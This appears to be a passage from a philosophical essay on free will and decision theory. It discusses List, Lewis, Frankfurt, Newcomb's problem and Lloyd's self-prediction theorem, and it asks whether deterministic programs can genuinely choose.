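List holds that an agent's alternatives must be real, not just imagined. He notes that decision theorists distinguish the options available to a person from her "consideration set", the smaller group she thinks about. They would have little use for this distinction if options existed only in her imagination.

He proposes that what is possible depends on the level at which we describe the world. A micro-state is a complete physical description of a system at one moment. Many micro-states can realise the same psychological state, just as many arrangements of molecules can give a gas the same temperature.

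Suppose a woman is in the kitchen at 8:00, wondering whether to make tea or coffee. Let D be her psychological state: she likes both, knows that both are in the cupboard, and hasn't decided. Two micro-states, m1 and m2, realise D.

| Micro-state at 8:00 | Psychological state at 8:00 | Micro-state at 8:01 | What she does |
|---|---|---|---|
| m1 | D | m3 | Makes tea |
| m2 | D | m4 | Makes coffee |

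The laws of physics lead from m1 only to m3, and from m2 only to m4, so the physical process is deterministic. But D comes before tea in one row and before coffee in the other, so both actions are possible given D. If the woman is in m1, making coffee is physically impossible for her but possible at the psychological level. List thinks that questions about what people can do belong to psychology and the social sciences, which describe people in terms of states like D, so he concludes that she can do either.

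One objection is that this is only ignorance of detail, since someone who knew she was in m1 could predict the tea. List answers that such a person would only know that physics is deterministic, which he has already granted. D leaves both actions open whether or not anyone knows the micro-state. He adds that there may be no lowest level at which to settle the matter. He and Marcus Pivato have shown that one can consistently describe an endless series of levels that alternate between deterministic and indeterministic.

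He seems to be right that the branching is a fact about how D relates to what happens next and not a result of ignorance, since even an observer who knew everything would agree with it. But the woman is in D because she is in m1, and the critic asks what is possible for her given that she is in m1.

Birch (2020), in *Free Will and the Cross-Level Consequence Argument*, develops this complaint. He points out that List counts an action as possible for an agent if it fits the agent's psychological past, whether or not it fits the physical past. That definition already assumes compatibilism, so List cannot use it to argue for compatibilism. Birch suggests adding the principle that nothing is possible for an agent unless it is also physically possible. The consequence argument then works again. For the woman in m1 to make coffee, one of these things would have to be different:

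- the physical past, so that she was in m2 at 8:00
- the laws, so that m1 led to m4
- the relation between the levels, so that m3 was a state in which she makes coffee

If none of them is up to her, then making coffee isn't either.

List regards arguments that mix the levels as a category mistake. Birch replies that people mix them all the time. For example, "I cannot stop a virus mutating" makes sense, though it refers to both a person's ability and a physical event. He admits that a compatibilist can reject his extra principle, though he expects many to find it hard to deny.

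I think Birch is right that the toy case illustrates compatibilism but does not prove it. List's separate argument is that we should believe in whatever our best explanations require, and the sciences of human behaviour explain what people do by treating them as choosing among options. Nobody denies that unemployment exists just because quantum mechanics does not mention it. But List's argument also requires that real options be compatible with the rest of science, which Birch disputes. And an economist may not need anything stronger than the claim that a shopper would have got the coffee if she had chosen it.

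Coins and weather raise a different problem. "Somebody flicked the coin into the air" fits many exact speeds and spins, some of which lead to heads and some to tails. A weather map showing only average temperatures and pressures may likewise fit both rain and sunshine tomorrow. Yet neither the coin nor the weather chooses. List answers that indeterminism from randomness is different from indeterminism from having options. He also requires a free agent to have goals, and intentions that cause its actions. This excludes coins and weather, but it means that choosers differ from them mainly in comparing options and having goals, and only a little in branching.

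Some choices may not branch at all. Schwarz describes Jack, who needs to get into town and can take the bus for £2 or hire a limousine for £2,000. Jack is not rich, and his goals and beliefs fully explain why he takes the bus. Perhaps no micro-state that realises his state of mind leads to the limousine. A table for Jack would then contain only one action, although it seems he could hire the limousine, however foolish that would be. List, who says that options need not be equally likely, can reply that the limousine is still an available option, but availability must then mean something other than the branching in the table.

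Chess programs raise the same difficulty. Suppose one program's goals and beliefs about the position always settle its move, while another program breaks ties by consulting the computer's clock. The same goals and beliefs can lead to different moves only in the second program. But it would be odd to conclude that only the second could ever have moved differently, since the clock has nothing to do with the merits of the move.

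### Able to break a law?

David Lewis answered van Inwagen in "Are We Free to Break the Laws?" (1981). Van Inwagen later called it "the finest essay that has ever been written in defense of compatibilism" (quoted in the Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews article on his book *Thinking about Free Will*).

Lewis accepts that if the judge had raised his hand in a deterministic world, some law of nature would have been broken. He distinguishes a weak and a strong ability to break a law. A person has the weak ability if he can do something such that, if he did it, a law would be broken. He has the strong ability if he can do something that would itself break a law or cause an event that did. Someone who could throw a stone faster than light would have the strong ability, and Lewis agrees that nobody has it.

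The judge needs only the weak ability. Lewis thinks that if the judge had raised his hand, the past would have been the same until shortly before T, when a small breach of the laws, perhaps a few neurons firing differently, would have led him to raise it. Raising his hand would not have broken any law or caused a breach of one, because the breach would already have happened.

In the strong sense, premise 6 is true, because the judge could not have falsified the laws by his act or its effects. But premise 5 is then false, because raising his hand would itself have been enough to make "P₀ and L" false without itself making L false. No world with that past and those laws contains the raised hand. In the weak sense, premise 6 is false, because the judge could have done something such that L would have been false if he had done it. The argument needs a single sense in which both premises are true,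 and van Inwagen's physicist example does not supply one. It supports premise 6 only in the strong sense, because the accelerator would cause the breach.

In a later paper, "Freedom to Break the Laws", van Inwagen replied that Lewis's view still commits compatibilists to an ability to perform miracles. *Are we free to work miracles?*, an article in the journal Religious Studies, answers that his definition of a miracle is too broad, because an event that results from a breach of the laws need not itself be a miracle. That seems right about the judge's hand. Some readers will still find it incredible that using an ordinary ability would involve a breach of natural law, even one the person does not cause.

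In *Lewis's response to the Consequence Argument revisited*, Beebee defends Lewis against the charge about miracles but argues that his view of what laws are gives him no way to rule out the strong ability. To do so, she argues, he would need a broadly conditional account of abilities. Lewis did sketch an account of ability late in life, according to Beebee, Svedberg and Whittle in *Nihil Obstat*. He left the outline of a paper in which a person is able to do something if and only if there is no obstacle to doing it, where an obstacle is a "robust preventer" of the act. Presumably a locked door is an obstacle to leaving a room, but a mild preference for staying is not.

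The need for such an account is clear in the case of machines. Suppose the program that played B had played A instead. On Lewis's approach, a tiny breach of the laws would have happened first, perhaps turning a stored 3 into a 7, and the program would then have played A without breaking any law itself. But a similarly small breach could have made a tossed coin land differently, and a coin has no ability to choose heads. Lewis's distinction blocks the consequence argument, but it does not identify which systems could have done otherwise in the sense that matters for choice.

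In *Breakin' the Law*, Nelson accepts that an ability to break laws adequately answers the consequence argument, but he thinks it does not adequately answer what he considers the strongest case against compatibilism, which is that determinism takes away our control.

### Choosing without alternatives

Some philosophers think it was a mistake to look for alternatives. Harry Frankfurt argued in 1969 that a person can be responsible for an act even if he could not have avoided it. In one version of his example, a demon monitors a person's deliberation and will intervene if the person is about to make a certain choice. The person makes the other choice for his own reasons, so the demon never intervenes. The person had no alternative, yet he seems to have chosen as he would have without the demon.

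List discusses Daniel Dennett's example of Martin Luther. When the church authorities asked Luther to renounce his criticism of the Catholic Church, he refused and is supposed to have said, "Here I stand; I can do no other." Dennett observes that we regard this as a free choice, because the act was Luther's own even if he could not have done anything else. List replies that Luther could have recanted, but only by abandoning his values. This is a good reply, because people often say "I can't" when they mean that they would have to give up too much, and Luther probably meant something similar.

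Frankfurt's demon is harder to dismiss, but he has to predict the choice. Schwarz points out that if acts of will were instantaneous and had no causes, perhaps no demon could predict them. An incompatibilist who believes in such acts can say that the person was free to begin the other choice. If the demon relies on earlier events that determine what the person will choose, the incompatibilist will deny that the choice was free.

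An engineer could build the machine version without a demon. To a program that compares A and B, she adds a second routine that monitors the calculation and replaces the answer with B if A is about to come out ahead. Suppose A is worth 3 and B is worth 5, so the routine does nothing and the program plays B. The routine means that the program could not have played A even if A had scored higher. But if the calculation was a choice before she added the routine, it is hard to see why the same calculation would stop being one when the routine does nothing.

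If Frankfurt is right, the machine's inability to do otherwise is not enough to support the argument from determination. A critic would need another reason to think that a fixed output is not a choice. The critic might start from Dennett's remark that Luther's act was his own and argue that the program's act is not its own, because its goal came from a programmer.

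## How states of the world depend on a choice

Frankfurt's cases concern how an act comes about, but a critic can also ask what difference the act makes. If the past and the laws of nature have already fixed what a program will do, they have also fixed the consequences, so it may seem that nothing depends on the program's comparison of its options. Decision theory, the study of rational choice, can be used to assess this objection.

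### A table of acts and states

Decision theorists often describe a choice with a table. Each row stands for an act, each column for a state of the world that matters to the result, and each cell contains an outcome. An online FAQ on decision theory co-written by crazy88 (2013) gives the example of fire insurance. A householder can pay $100 for a policy that pays out $100,000 if the house burns down, and the two states are fire and no fire. Buying the policy turns out better if there is a fire and worse if there isn't, so the householder has to consider how likely a fire is.

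Sometimes one act has the best outcome in every state of the world. Decision theorists say that this act dominates the others, and under the dominance principle the chooser should take it. The principle is attractive because it requires no probabilities.

It can also go badly wrong. Suppose a gang demands 10 in protection money from a shopkeeper. If the gang smashes up the shop, the damage will cost 400. She puts the chance of damage at 5% if she pays and 90% if she refuses.

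| | Cost if there is damage | Cost if there is no damage | Chance of damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | 410 | 10 | 5% |
| Refuse | 400 | 0 | 90% |

Refusing costs 10 less in each column, so it dominates paying. But the expected cost of paying is 10 + 0.05 × 400 = 30, and the expected cost of refusing is 0.90 × 400 = 360.

The dominance argument compares the two acts within each column. It works only if act-state independence holds, meaning that which state obtains does not depend on which act the shopkeeper chooses. That condition fails here because her act makes a large difference to which column she ends up in. If the chance of damage were *p* either way, the expected cost would be 10 + 400*p* for paying and 400*p* for refusing, so she should refuse. Paying becomes worthwhile once it lowers the chance of damage by more than 10/400, or 2.5 percentage points.

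The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* describes a student who makes the same mistake. He reasons that studying is wasted effort whether he is going to pass his exam or fail it. So he decides not to study, although studying would make him more likely to pass.

The shopkeeper can make the states independent of her choice by describing them differently. Suppose the gang has already chosen a policy towards her, but she doesn't know what it is.

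| The gang's policy | Chance | Cost of paying | Cost of refusing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smash the shop whatever she does | 5% | 410 | 400 |
| Smash it only if she refuses | 85% | 10 | 400 |
| Leave it alone whatever she does | 10% | 10 | 0 |

The expected costs are still 30 and 360, but refusing no longer dominates, because paying is much cheaper if the gang has the second policy. David Lewis based his version of decision theory on states of this kind, which he called dependency hypotheses. Each is a hypothesis about how the things the agent cares about depend causally on what she does now. Even if the gang's policy is fixed long before she decides, the damage can still depend on her decision.

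### Causes, signs and copies

The shopkeeper's payment influences the gang, so the damage depends *causally* on what she does. A state depends *evidentially* on an act if learning of the act should change how confident one is in the state. An act that causes a state is usually also evidence for it, but an act can be evidence for a state without causing it. Suppose Jack could take the bus or hire a limousine, and would hire the limousine only if he were immensely rich. News that he had hired it would be good evidence of his wealth, but nobody would advise him to hire it in order to be rich. Schwarz observes that people evaluate an option by reasoning forward to its results, not backward to whatever might have led someone to take it.

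Schwarz's textbook, *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, gives a more tempting case. In the 1950s, tobacco companies suggested that a genetic disposition causes both a desire to smoke and cancer. Suppose a woman believes this. She values smoking at 1 and cancer at −10, and she thinks her probability of cancer is 80% if she smokes and 20% if she doesn't. In evidential decision theory, outcomes are weighted by their probability given the act, so smoking has a value of 1 − 8 = −7 and not smoking has a value of −2. In causal decision theory, only what the act would bring about matters. Since she believes that smoking doesn't cause cancer, giving it up would deprive her of the pleasure without reducing her risk.

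A third kind of dependence arises when the same procedure runs in more than one place. Two copies of a calculator program, each given 17 + 25, will display 42. Neither display causes the other, but they match because both programs compute the same function of the same input. Anyone who works out the procedure's result for that input knows what both machines will show. Drescher relies on this when he says he can predict another competent person's answer to a sum by doing the sum himself.

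He applies the idea to the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each write "cooperate" or "defect" without communicating. In his version, they receive $99 each if both cooperate and $1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector receives $100 and the other player nothing. Whatever the other player does, a player earns $1 more by defecting. But if the players are copies of one deterministic program with the same inputs, they will write the same word, so they can only receive $99 each or $1 each.

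Philosophers disagree about whether this should affect what a player does. In *Can you control the past?*, Joe Carlsmith argues that someone with a perfect software twin can control what the twin does, even what it writes on a whiteboard light-years away. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, however, players who know that they think alike are still better off defecting. One player's cooperation is a good sign that the other will cooperate, but it doesn't make the other do so.

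A causal theorist can correctly add that the match between copies has an ordinary cause, since somebody copied the program. But a shared cause such as the tobacco companies' gene only makes two things likely to occur together, whereas two copies that work properly must give the same output when their inputs are the same. *Cheating Death in Damascus* argues that the dependency hypotheses of causal decision theory are too limited, and proposes functional decision theory instead. An agent using that theory considers what would happen if its decision procedure gave each possible output everywhere the procedure runs.

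Most people who face a prisoner's dilemma are not copies of each other. Drescher's argument assumes that both players will find the correct solution and know this about each other. He considered it an open question how far the argument extends to less rational people.

### Raising a hand for the sake of the past

Drescher also argues that a person can have a choice about the remote past. In the *Transcript* of his talk, he asks his audience to assume a deterministic universe and defines a predicate, P. P is true of the universe at a given moment if and only if the laws of physics lead from its state at that moment to Drescher's right hand being up a billion years later. Suppose he would like P to have been true a billion years ago. He need only raise his hand now for P to have been true then. If he keeps his hand down, P was false.

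He does not claim to change the past or cause anything in it. But in a deterministic universe he cannot change whether he raises his hand now either, since that was also settled long ago. He concludes that he has exactly as much choice about P as about raising his hand, and therefore that people sometimes have a choice about things they can neither change nor cause. If someone wanted P to have been true but kept his hand down because nobody can alter the past, he would give up something he could have had.

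One objection is that this confuses correlation with control. A barometer falls when a storm approaches, but nobody can prevent the storm by pushing the needle up. Drescher can answer that pushing the needle breaks the correlation, whereas in a deterministic universe nothing he does with his hand can break its connection with P. That difference is real, but even an unbreakable connection need not give control in both directions. Raising the hand had no effect on the past state that led to it.

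If "having a choice about" something requires influence over it, Drescher has no choice about P. He could accept this and say he means something weaker. But the disagreement becomes practical when money depends on it. The philosopher Arif Ahmed devised a pair of bets on the proposition that the past was such as to cause the bettor to take Bet 2.

| | The past leads to Bet 2 | The past leads to Bet 1 |
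|---|---|---|
| Take Bet 1 | Win $10 | Lose $1 |
| Take Bet 2 | Win $1 | Lose $10 |

In *Causal Decision Theory is false*, Ahmed discusses a woman called Suzie who has to choose between two bets under soft determinism, the view that she acts freely although the distant past and the laws of nature determine what she does. Whether the past led to Bet 1 or to Bet 2, Bet 1 is $9 better. But in a deterministic world, anyone who takes Bet 1 has a past that led to that choice, and loses $1, while anyone who takes Bet 2 wins $1. If the past counts as independent of the act because the act cannot cause it, causal decision theory favours Bet 1, the losing bet.

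Schwarz does not share Ahmed's intuition about bets on the past. In *Fixing the Past and the Laws (EDC, ch.5)*, he points out that such a proposition implies something about what the bettor will do, so it is not clearly outside her causal control. The same applies to P. A woman who has a child today makes it true that her grandmother, who died forty years ago, has a great-grandchild. Nobody finds this mysterious, as they would if she could influence how the particles in her grandmother's kitchen were arranged. Drescher defines P by what his hand does now, although it sounds like a fact of the second sort because it concerns the state of the universe a billion years ago.

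Drescher's argument also depends on the truth of a counterfactual, a statement of what would be the case if some condition held, whether or not it does. Here the counterfactual is that if he had kept his hand down, P would have been false. Lewis would disagree, because on his view a late breach of the laws would have kept the hand down. The universe a billion years ago would still have been in a state from which the actual laws lead to a raised hand, so P would still have been true. Drescher admits that he has no formal theory of such counterfactuals, and one that works for deterministic worlds has proved hard to find.

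### Jocasta's answer

Schwarz illustrates the difficulty with the example of Jocasta, who believes that the universe conforms to certain deterministic laws, L. Someone asks her whether it does. She wants only to tell the truth, so she answers "yes". Given what she believes, this is plainly the right answer, and an account of choice should be able to explain why "no" would have been worse.

Because L is deterministic, if two worlds that perfectly obey it are alike at any time, they are alike at all times. So if Jocasta is right about her world, a world in which she answers "no" must either break L at some point or differ from hers at every time.

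Lewis holds that if Jocasta had said "no", L would have been broken and therefore false, so "no" would have been true. Either answer would have been true, so she has no reason to prefer "yes". Schwarz credits Ahmed with showing that the result gets worse if she is slightly unsure. Suppose she is 99% confident of L. Her "yes" has a 99% chance of being true. But if L holds, saying "no" would have made L false, and if L doesn't hold, "no" would almost certainly have been true anyway. So on Lewis's view she should deny a theory she is 99% sure of.

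Cian Dorr prefers to hold the laws fixed. In *Against Counterfactual Miracles* (2016), he argues that if something had happened that didn't, history would have been different all the way back, though in typical cases only very slightly until shortly before the event. This gives the right result about L. If Jocasta had said "no", L would still have held, and her answer would have been false.

But the questioner could ask about the past instead. Suppose Jocasta believes that some event E took place, and that E is one of the details that would have been different if she had answered differently. She says "yes". On Dorr's view, if she had said "no", E would not have taken place, so "no" would have been true. If she has even a slight doubt about E, "no" would again be the better answer.

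Dorr's problem seems less serious than Lewis's. People often have opinions about the laws of nature, but the slight differences Dorr has in mind would usually be details that nobody noticed or recorded. Schwarz concedes that in worlds like ours it would be hard for Jocasta to have evidence about such a detail, but replies that we can still judge her answer given her beliefs, however she came by them.

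In *Decision-making under determinism*, Schwarz traces the trouble to a fact about causal control. Jocasta has no causal control over the distant past or the laws, but together they logically entail her answer, which she does seem to control. So facts outside her causal control can entail a fact within it, and nobody can hold both the past and the laws fixed while supposing a different answer. Van Inwagen would draw the opposite conclusion, since his second rule implies that if she can't alter the past or the laws, she can't alter her answer.

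Several philosophers have looked for a way out:

- Gallow (2022), in *Causal counterfactuals without miracles or backtracking*, argues that on the relevant readings neither the laws nor the initial conditions would have been different.
- *Law-Abiding Causal Decision Theory*, by Timothy Williamson and Alexander Sandgren, suggests adding impossible worlds to the theory of counterfactuals, or describing the troublesome decisions in terms that keep referring to the same things in every possible situation.
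- List, in *Special-science counterfactuals*, applies his account of higher-level possibility to many counterfactuals outside fundamental physics.

Schwarz himself suggests that an agent might do best to represent its options as having effects but no causes.

These difficulties are no reason to favour people over machines. The same problem would arise if Jocasta were a program that answers questions about physics.

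### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb devised the best-known test of these ideas in 1960, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. A chooser faces a transparent box containing $1,000 and an opaque box containing either $1,000,000 or nothing. She can take only the opaque box, or both. A reliable predictor has already put the million in the opaque box if it predicted she would take only that box, and left it empty if it predicted she would take both. She knows all this and wants as much money as possible.

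| | Predicted: one box | Predicted: both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Suppose the predictor is right 99% of the time, whichever choice people make. Evidential decision theory uses the probability of each prediction given the act:

- One box: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000
- Both boxes: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

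Causal decision theory treats the contents of the opaque box as settled. If *q* is the chooser's probability that the million is there, taking only that box is worth $1,000,000*q* and taking both is worth $1,000,000*q* + $1,000. Taking both is better by $1,000 whatever *q* is.

The table has the same form as the shopkeeper's. One row is better in every column, but the other has the higher expected value when the probabilities are conditional on the act. The two theories agree that the shopkeeper should pay, because her payment causes the gang to leave her alone. They disagree in this case because taking only one box does not affect what is in it.

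On the evidential calculation, taking one box is better whenever the predictor is more than 50.05% accurate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues that even a perfectly reliable predictor would not change the causal argument, because someone who took one box would still have done better by taking both.

People who take one box are nearly always richer afterwards, and many philosophers regard this as a decisive reason to take one box. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* gives the causal theorist's answer that people who fly business class are also richer than people who fly economy, but flying business class would not make anybody rich. The people who found a million in the opaque box took $1,000,000 when they could have taken $1,001,000. The book also describes a friend who has seen inside the box and will signal which choice would pay better, and she would signal "both" whatever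 she saw.

Drescher holds that Newcomb's problem makes a million dollars depend on a predicate like P, since the money is there if and only if the earlier state of the universe leads to taking a single box. Some two-boxers compare the problem to an exam that gives marks only for wrong answers. Drescher replies that the chooser, unlike the student, knows about the rigging and can take it into account.

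*What does Newcomb's paradox teach us?* (Wolpert and Benford 2010) argues that one-boxers and two-boxers are playing different games. One-boxers assume that the predictor sets how the prediction varies with the choice, and that the chooser then sets the choice. Two-boxers assume that the chooser can act independently of the prediction. In general, the two assumptions cannot both hold. For example, if the chooser takes both boxes with probability 3/4 whatever the prediction was, the predictor cannot always be right. The paper seems to identify the assumption about dependence that one-boxers make. But many causal theorists would reject its description of their own side, since they accept that the choice and the prediction go together and deny only that the choice affects the prediction.

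Jocasta's case creates a further problem for two-boxers. Explaining why she should endorse L seems to require holding L fixed when supposing that she answers differently. But if the laws stay fixed, the past must vary with her act, and so must any prediction based on the past. In *Confession of a causal decision theorist*, Adam Elga considers a similar case in which someone endorses a set of deterministic laws by raising a hand. He argues that no theory that evaluates acts by supposing them performed can recommend both endorsing the laws in that case and taking both boxes in a matching Newcomb problem.

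### A predictor that runs a copy

Nobody knows how to predict people this well. Slezak (2005), in *Newcomb's Problem as Cognitive Illusion*, goes further and argues that the problem is incoherent, because the predictor is only a disguise for a game that the chooser plays against himself. He thinks the link between choice and prediction is science fiction, and that looking for a causal explanation of it is a mistake.

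If the chooser is a program, however, an engineer can link the prediction to the choice. The predictor runs a copy of the program on a description of the problem and fills the opaque box according to the output. The original then runs on the same description. If the program is deterministic in the engineer's sense and the hardware works, the outputs match, so the program receives either $1,000,000 or $1,000. This arrangement is coherent as long as the program does not learn the prediction in advance and does not also have to simulate the predictor.

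The case for taking one box is much stronger here than for a person. A program that considers what its procedure outputs on this input is considering both runs at once, and "one box" is the better output. The program may also be unable to tell which run it is. Suppose it thinks each equally likely and cares about how much the original receives. If it is the copy, outputting "one box" *causes* the predictor to put in the million. If it is the original, the same output costs $1,000. The average gain is $500,000 and the average loss is $500, so even causal reasoning favours one box.

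But the original might have a clock, or some other evidence that the copy has already run. A causal theorist can then say that the predictor has filled the box, the copy has stopped, and nothing the original does will alter what is inside. If a technician reached into the original at that point and switched its output to "both boxes", the owner would gain $1,000. The causal theorist thinks the program should evaluate its options in the same way, by supposing that its own output changes and everything earlier stays the same. (A clock reading that the copy did not have would also make the two inputs different, so the outputs would no longer have to match.)

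The two sides disagree about whether to evaluate a program's output as if it could change in one place only. The technician changes one run without changing the procedure. The original cannot change its output this way, because its procedure produces the same reasons for taking both boxes as the copy's does on the same input. Evaluating an output as if it could change alone therefore seems a mistake for a program that knows it has an exact copy with the same inputs. This does not support one-boxing by people, whose predictors would have to rely on much weaker similarities.

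Both sides can agree that if the engineer writes the program before the predictor copies it, she should write one that takes only one box, because her decision causally affects both runs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy likewise accepts that, before the prediction, it may be rational for people to cultivate a disposition to take one box, even if taking one box is irrational when the time comes.

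Drescher would take only the larger box even if it were transparent and he could see the million inside. In this version, the predictor supplies the million only if a simulation shows that he would leave the $1,000 behind after seeing the million. He admits that this conclusion is shockingly counter-intuitive, but defends it partly by pointing out that someone disposed to take both boxes would never see the million.

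### The reply to fatalism

Fatalism here means the view that there is no point in doing anything in particular because the future is already fixed. The shopkeeper might have used the same reasoning to refuse to pay. If the gang is going to smash the shop, paying won't help, and if it isn't, there is no need to pay.

Which column the shopkeeper is in can depend on which row she chooses, even if determinism is true and the past and the laws have already settled the column. As Drescher puts it, "inalterability does not imply futility". Suppose the world is deterministic, the shopkeeper compares the costs and pays, and the gang leaves her alone. Earlier events fixed her payment and, through it, the gang's response. If she had refused, the gang would have smashed the shop.

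Lewis and Dorr could both accept this counterfactual, since neither has any reason to suppose that the gang would have had a different policy if she had refused. The difficulty about Jocasta's answer therefore does not affect ordinary cases.

A programmer could demonstrate the dependence in a virtual world. Suppose 1,000 shops face gangs with the three policies in the proportions given above. One program refuses to pay because refusing dominates, and another compares expected costs and pays. If the programmer runs each program in all the shops, the first loses 360,000 and the second 30,000. Each run is deterministic, so repeating it would give the same total, but the two totals differ only because the programs differ.

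Drescher thinks one false intuition leads people both to fatalism and to taking two boxes in Newcomb's problem. But the reply to fatalism relies only on ordinary causal dependence, so it does not require his view of that problem. A committed two-boxer can still pay the gang and study for the exam.

The reply also does not require the shopkeeper to have a choice in any demanding sense. A lookup table containing only the instruction "pay" would protect the shops just as well, and their losses would depend on its output in the same way. The table compares nothing, so it does not choose even by Drescher's definition. A critic can accept that much depends on what a determined program selects and still deny that the program had any choice about selecting it. Van Inwagen takes this position about the judge, whose raised hand would have saved the criminal's life.

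## Why a deliberator treats its own choice as open

People making up their minds usually feel that they could still go either way. A critic of machine agency can take this feeling to show that a person's choice really is open, and conclude that her choosing can't be mechanical, because earlier events fix what a machine will do. This inference fails if a deliberating mechanism would also see its own choice as open.

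Philosophers have long held that deliberating involves seeing one's choice as open. Kapitan, in *Deliberation and the Presumption of Open Alternatives*, counts the agent's sense of having two or more open courses of action as integral to deliberation. According to *Closing the door on the belief in ability thesis*, all sides in the free will debate accept that rational deliberation presupposes a belief in freedom, but they disagree about what the belief is. Some think determinism would make this belief false, while others think it is only a kind of uncertainty, which a determinist can have too.

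### Two doors

In *An Essay on Free Will*, van Inwagen describes a man in a room with two doors who believes that one is unlocked and the other is locked and impassable, but doesn't know which is which. Van Inwagen suggests that the man cannot deliberate about which door to leave by. The philosopher Dana Nelkin thinks he can deliberate about which door to try, but not about which door to open.

Van Inwagen (2009), in *The Powers of Rational Beings*, gives a version with a single door. Someone is wondering whether to leave a room when she hears a click that may have been the door locking. She now believes neither that she can leave nor that she can't. Van Inwagen thinks she can't go on trying to decide whether to leave, though she can still decide whether to try the door, or whether to leave if it turns out to be unlocked. He concludes that he cannot try to decide between two acts unless he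 believes that both are possible for him.

These cases raise a problem for anyone who believes in determinism. Such a person thinks that all but one of her options are closed, and she usually doesn't know which one is open. If the man with two doors can't deliberate, it seems she never can.

But the cases do not show a difference between people and machines. A planning program that no longer had a record of whether the door was locked would have to do much the same thing van Inwagen describes. It would replace "leave the room" in its list of actions with "turn the handle", with one predicted result if the door opens and another if it doesn't.

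### What a deliberator has to believe

Caruso (2020), in *On the Compatibility of Rational Deliberation and Determinism*, maintains that people can deliberate rationally while believing in determinism. He says he did so that very morning, when he was choosing his clothes, and he is more certain of this than of any philosophical argument against it. His opponents can agree that he deliberated but deny that he did so rationally, because rational deliberation requires consistent beliefs. To show that his beliefs were consistent, Caruso relies on two conditions that Derk Pereboom proposed for rational deliberation:

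- The deliberator is not certain that she will take any particular option, or that she won't. She also does not believe that taking it would conflict with anything she treats as settled.
- She believes of each option that if she judged it best after deliberating, then under normal conditions she would take it on that basis.

The man with two doors can meet the condition about certainty, because he doesn't know which door he will leave by. He fails the condition about the effect of deliberating, because he believes that one of the doors would stay shut even if he judged it the better way out. A determinist choosing a shirt meets both conditions. She believes that earlier events have settled which shirt she will put on, but that they settled it through her judgement, so she still believes that she would put on whichever shirt she judged best.

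*Pereboom's Defense of Deliberation-Compatibilism* (2019) concludes that Pereboom still cannot explain why deliberating would be irrational in one scenario and rational in another that he accepts. We can challenge his conditions with a simple case. Suppose a woman believes that a device in her brain will stop her from judging tea best or from judging coffee best, but she doesn't know which. She can still believe that she would drink whichever she judged best, so she meets both conditions. Yet she may feel as stuck as the man with two doors, and a determinist also believes that something rules out one of the two judgements.

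Pereboom's defenders could reply that the device would block a judgement however good the reasons for it were, whereas deterministic causes normally affect a person's judgement through her reasons. That seems right, but it adds to his conditions the requirement that the deliberator believe her judgement will respond to the merits of the options.

In *Sceptical Deliberations*, Chevarie-Cossette argues that people who think they never have true alternatives cannot deliberate entirely rationally, because of the connection between deliberating and deciding. Even if this is correct, it does little to help a critic of machine agency, because a chess program has no opinion about determinism that could conflict with its search. Until the search ends, the program has no record of which move it will play, and its code makes it play whichever move scores highest. So it meets something like Pereboom's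 conditions, though it may be too simple to believe anything.

### Predicting one's own choice

Pereboom's conditions allow a deliberator to be nearly certain of what she will do. The philosopher Isaac Levi, by contrast, held that deliberation crowds out prediction, meaning that a rational agent who is still deciding between options cannot assign probabilities to her taking them.

One argument for this thesis concerns bets. Suppose a woman deciding between tea and coffee is 70% confident that she will have coffee. A ticket that pays $10 if she has coffee should be worth $7 to her. But once she holds the ticket, she can collect the $10 by choosing coffee. If she prefers tea only slightly, the ticket is worth almost $10 to her, so the price she would pay for it does not measure her confidence.

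Levi also worried about agents who are sure they will choose rationally. Once such an agent works out which option is best, she can rule out the others. She then no longer considers them possible, so she has nothing left to compare the best option with.

Alan Hájek replied in "Deliberation Welcomes Prediction" (2016) that rational deliberators can have probabilities for their own options. The betting argument does not seem to show otherwise. Offering the woman a ticket changes her decision, much as a cold thermometer changes the temperature of a small cup of tea. But she may have been 70% confident before the offer.

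An example in Lloyd (2013), *A Turing test for free will*, also supports Hájek. For years Lloyd went to the same restaurant in Santa Fe, spent a long time studying the menu and always ordered the half plate of chile rellenos. He felt that anything was possible until he chose, although his wife knew exactly what he was going to order. He could have made the same prediction from the same evidence, and he would probably still have studied the menu before choosing.

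### What Lloyd proved

Lloyd's main argument is that deciding systems cannot in general predict their own decisions, and that this is why people feel free. He treats a decider as a program *d* that receives a question *k* and answers 1 for yes or 0 for no, or runs forever. Turing had shown that no program can tell, for every program and every input, whether that program will eventually stop. Lloyd extends this result to show that no program can work out, for every decider and every question, whether the decider will reach a decision and, if so, what it will be.

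Real deciders don't have forever, so Lloyd also gives them a time limit, *T*, which depends on the length of the decider's description and of the question. If a decider has not answered within *T* steps, its silence counts as a no. He then argues as follows:

1. Suppose that a predictor, *f*(*d*, *k*), correctly gives every decider's answer to every question within the time limit.
2. Build a new decider, *g*, which takes the description of any decider *k*, uses the predictor to find out how *k* would answer when given its own description, and gives the opposite answer. So *g*(*k*) = 1 − *f*(*k*, *k*).
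3. Since *g* is a decider too, the predictor must be right about it, so *f*(*g*, *g*) = *g*(*g*).
4. But *g*(*g*) = 1 − *f*(*g*, *g*) because of the way *g* works, which contradicts step 3.

So there is no such predictor. A slower one does exist, since it can run each decider until the limit and see what happens.

This result concerns a single method that has to work for every decider and every question, and it implies only that the method must sometimes be slow. A particular decider can still be easy to predict. Anyone who has read a one-row lookup table can predict its output at once, and Lloyd's wife could predict him without simulating his brain.

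The proof also compares the predictor's time with the time limit, not with the time a given decider takes. And *g* needs a few extra steps to copy its input and reverse the answer, which Lloyd's sketch leaves out. So, strictly, a general predictor must sometimes take about as long as the limit allows. The theorem is about computational steps, not seconds, so a fast enough computer could still finish simulating a slow decider before the decider finished. Lloyd goes beyond the theorem when he writes that predicting people's decisions takes at least as much effort *on average* as making them.

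He proposes a test for whether a system is likely to believe that it has free will. The system asks itself four questions:

- Am I a decider?
- Do I decide by a process that a computer could in principle simulate?
- Can I model my own behaviour and that of other deciders, at least partially?
- Can I predict my own decisions beforehand?

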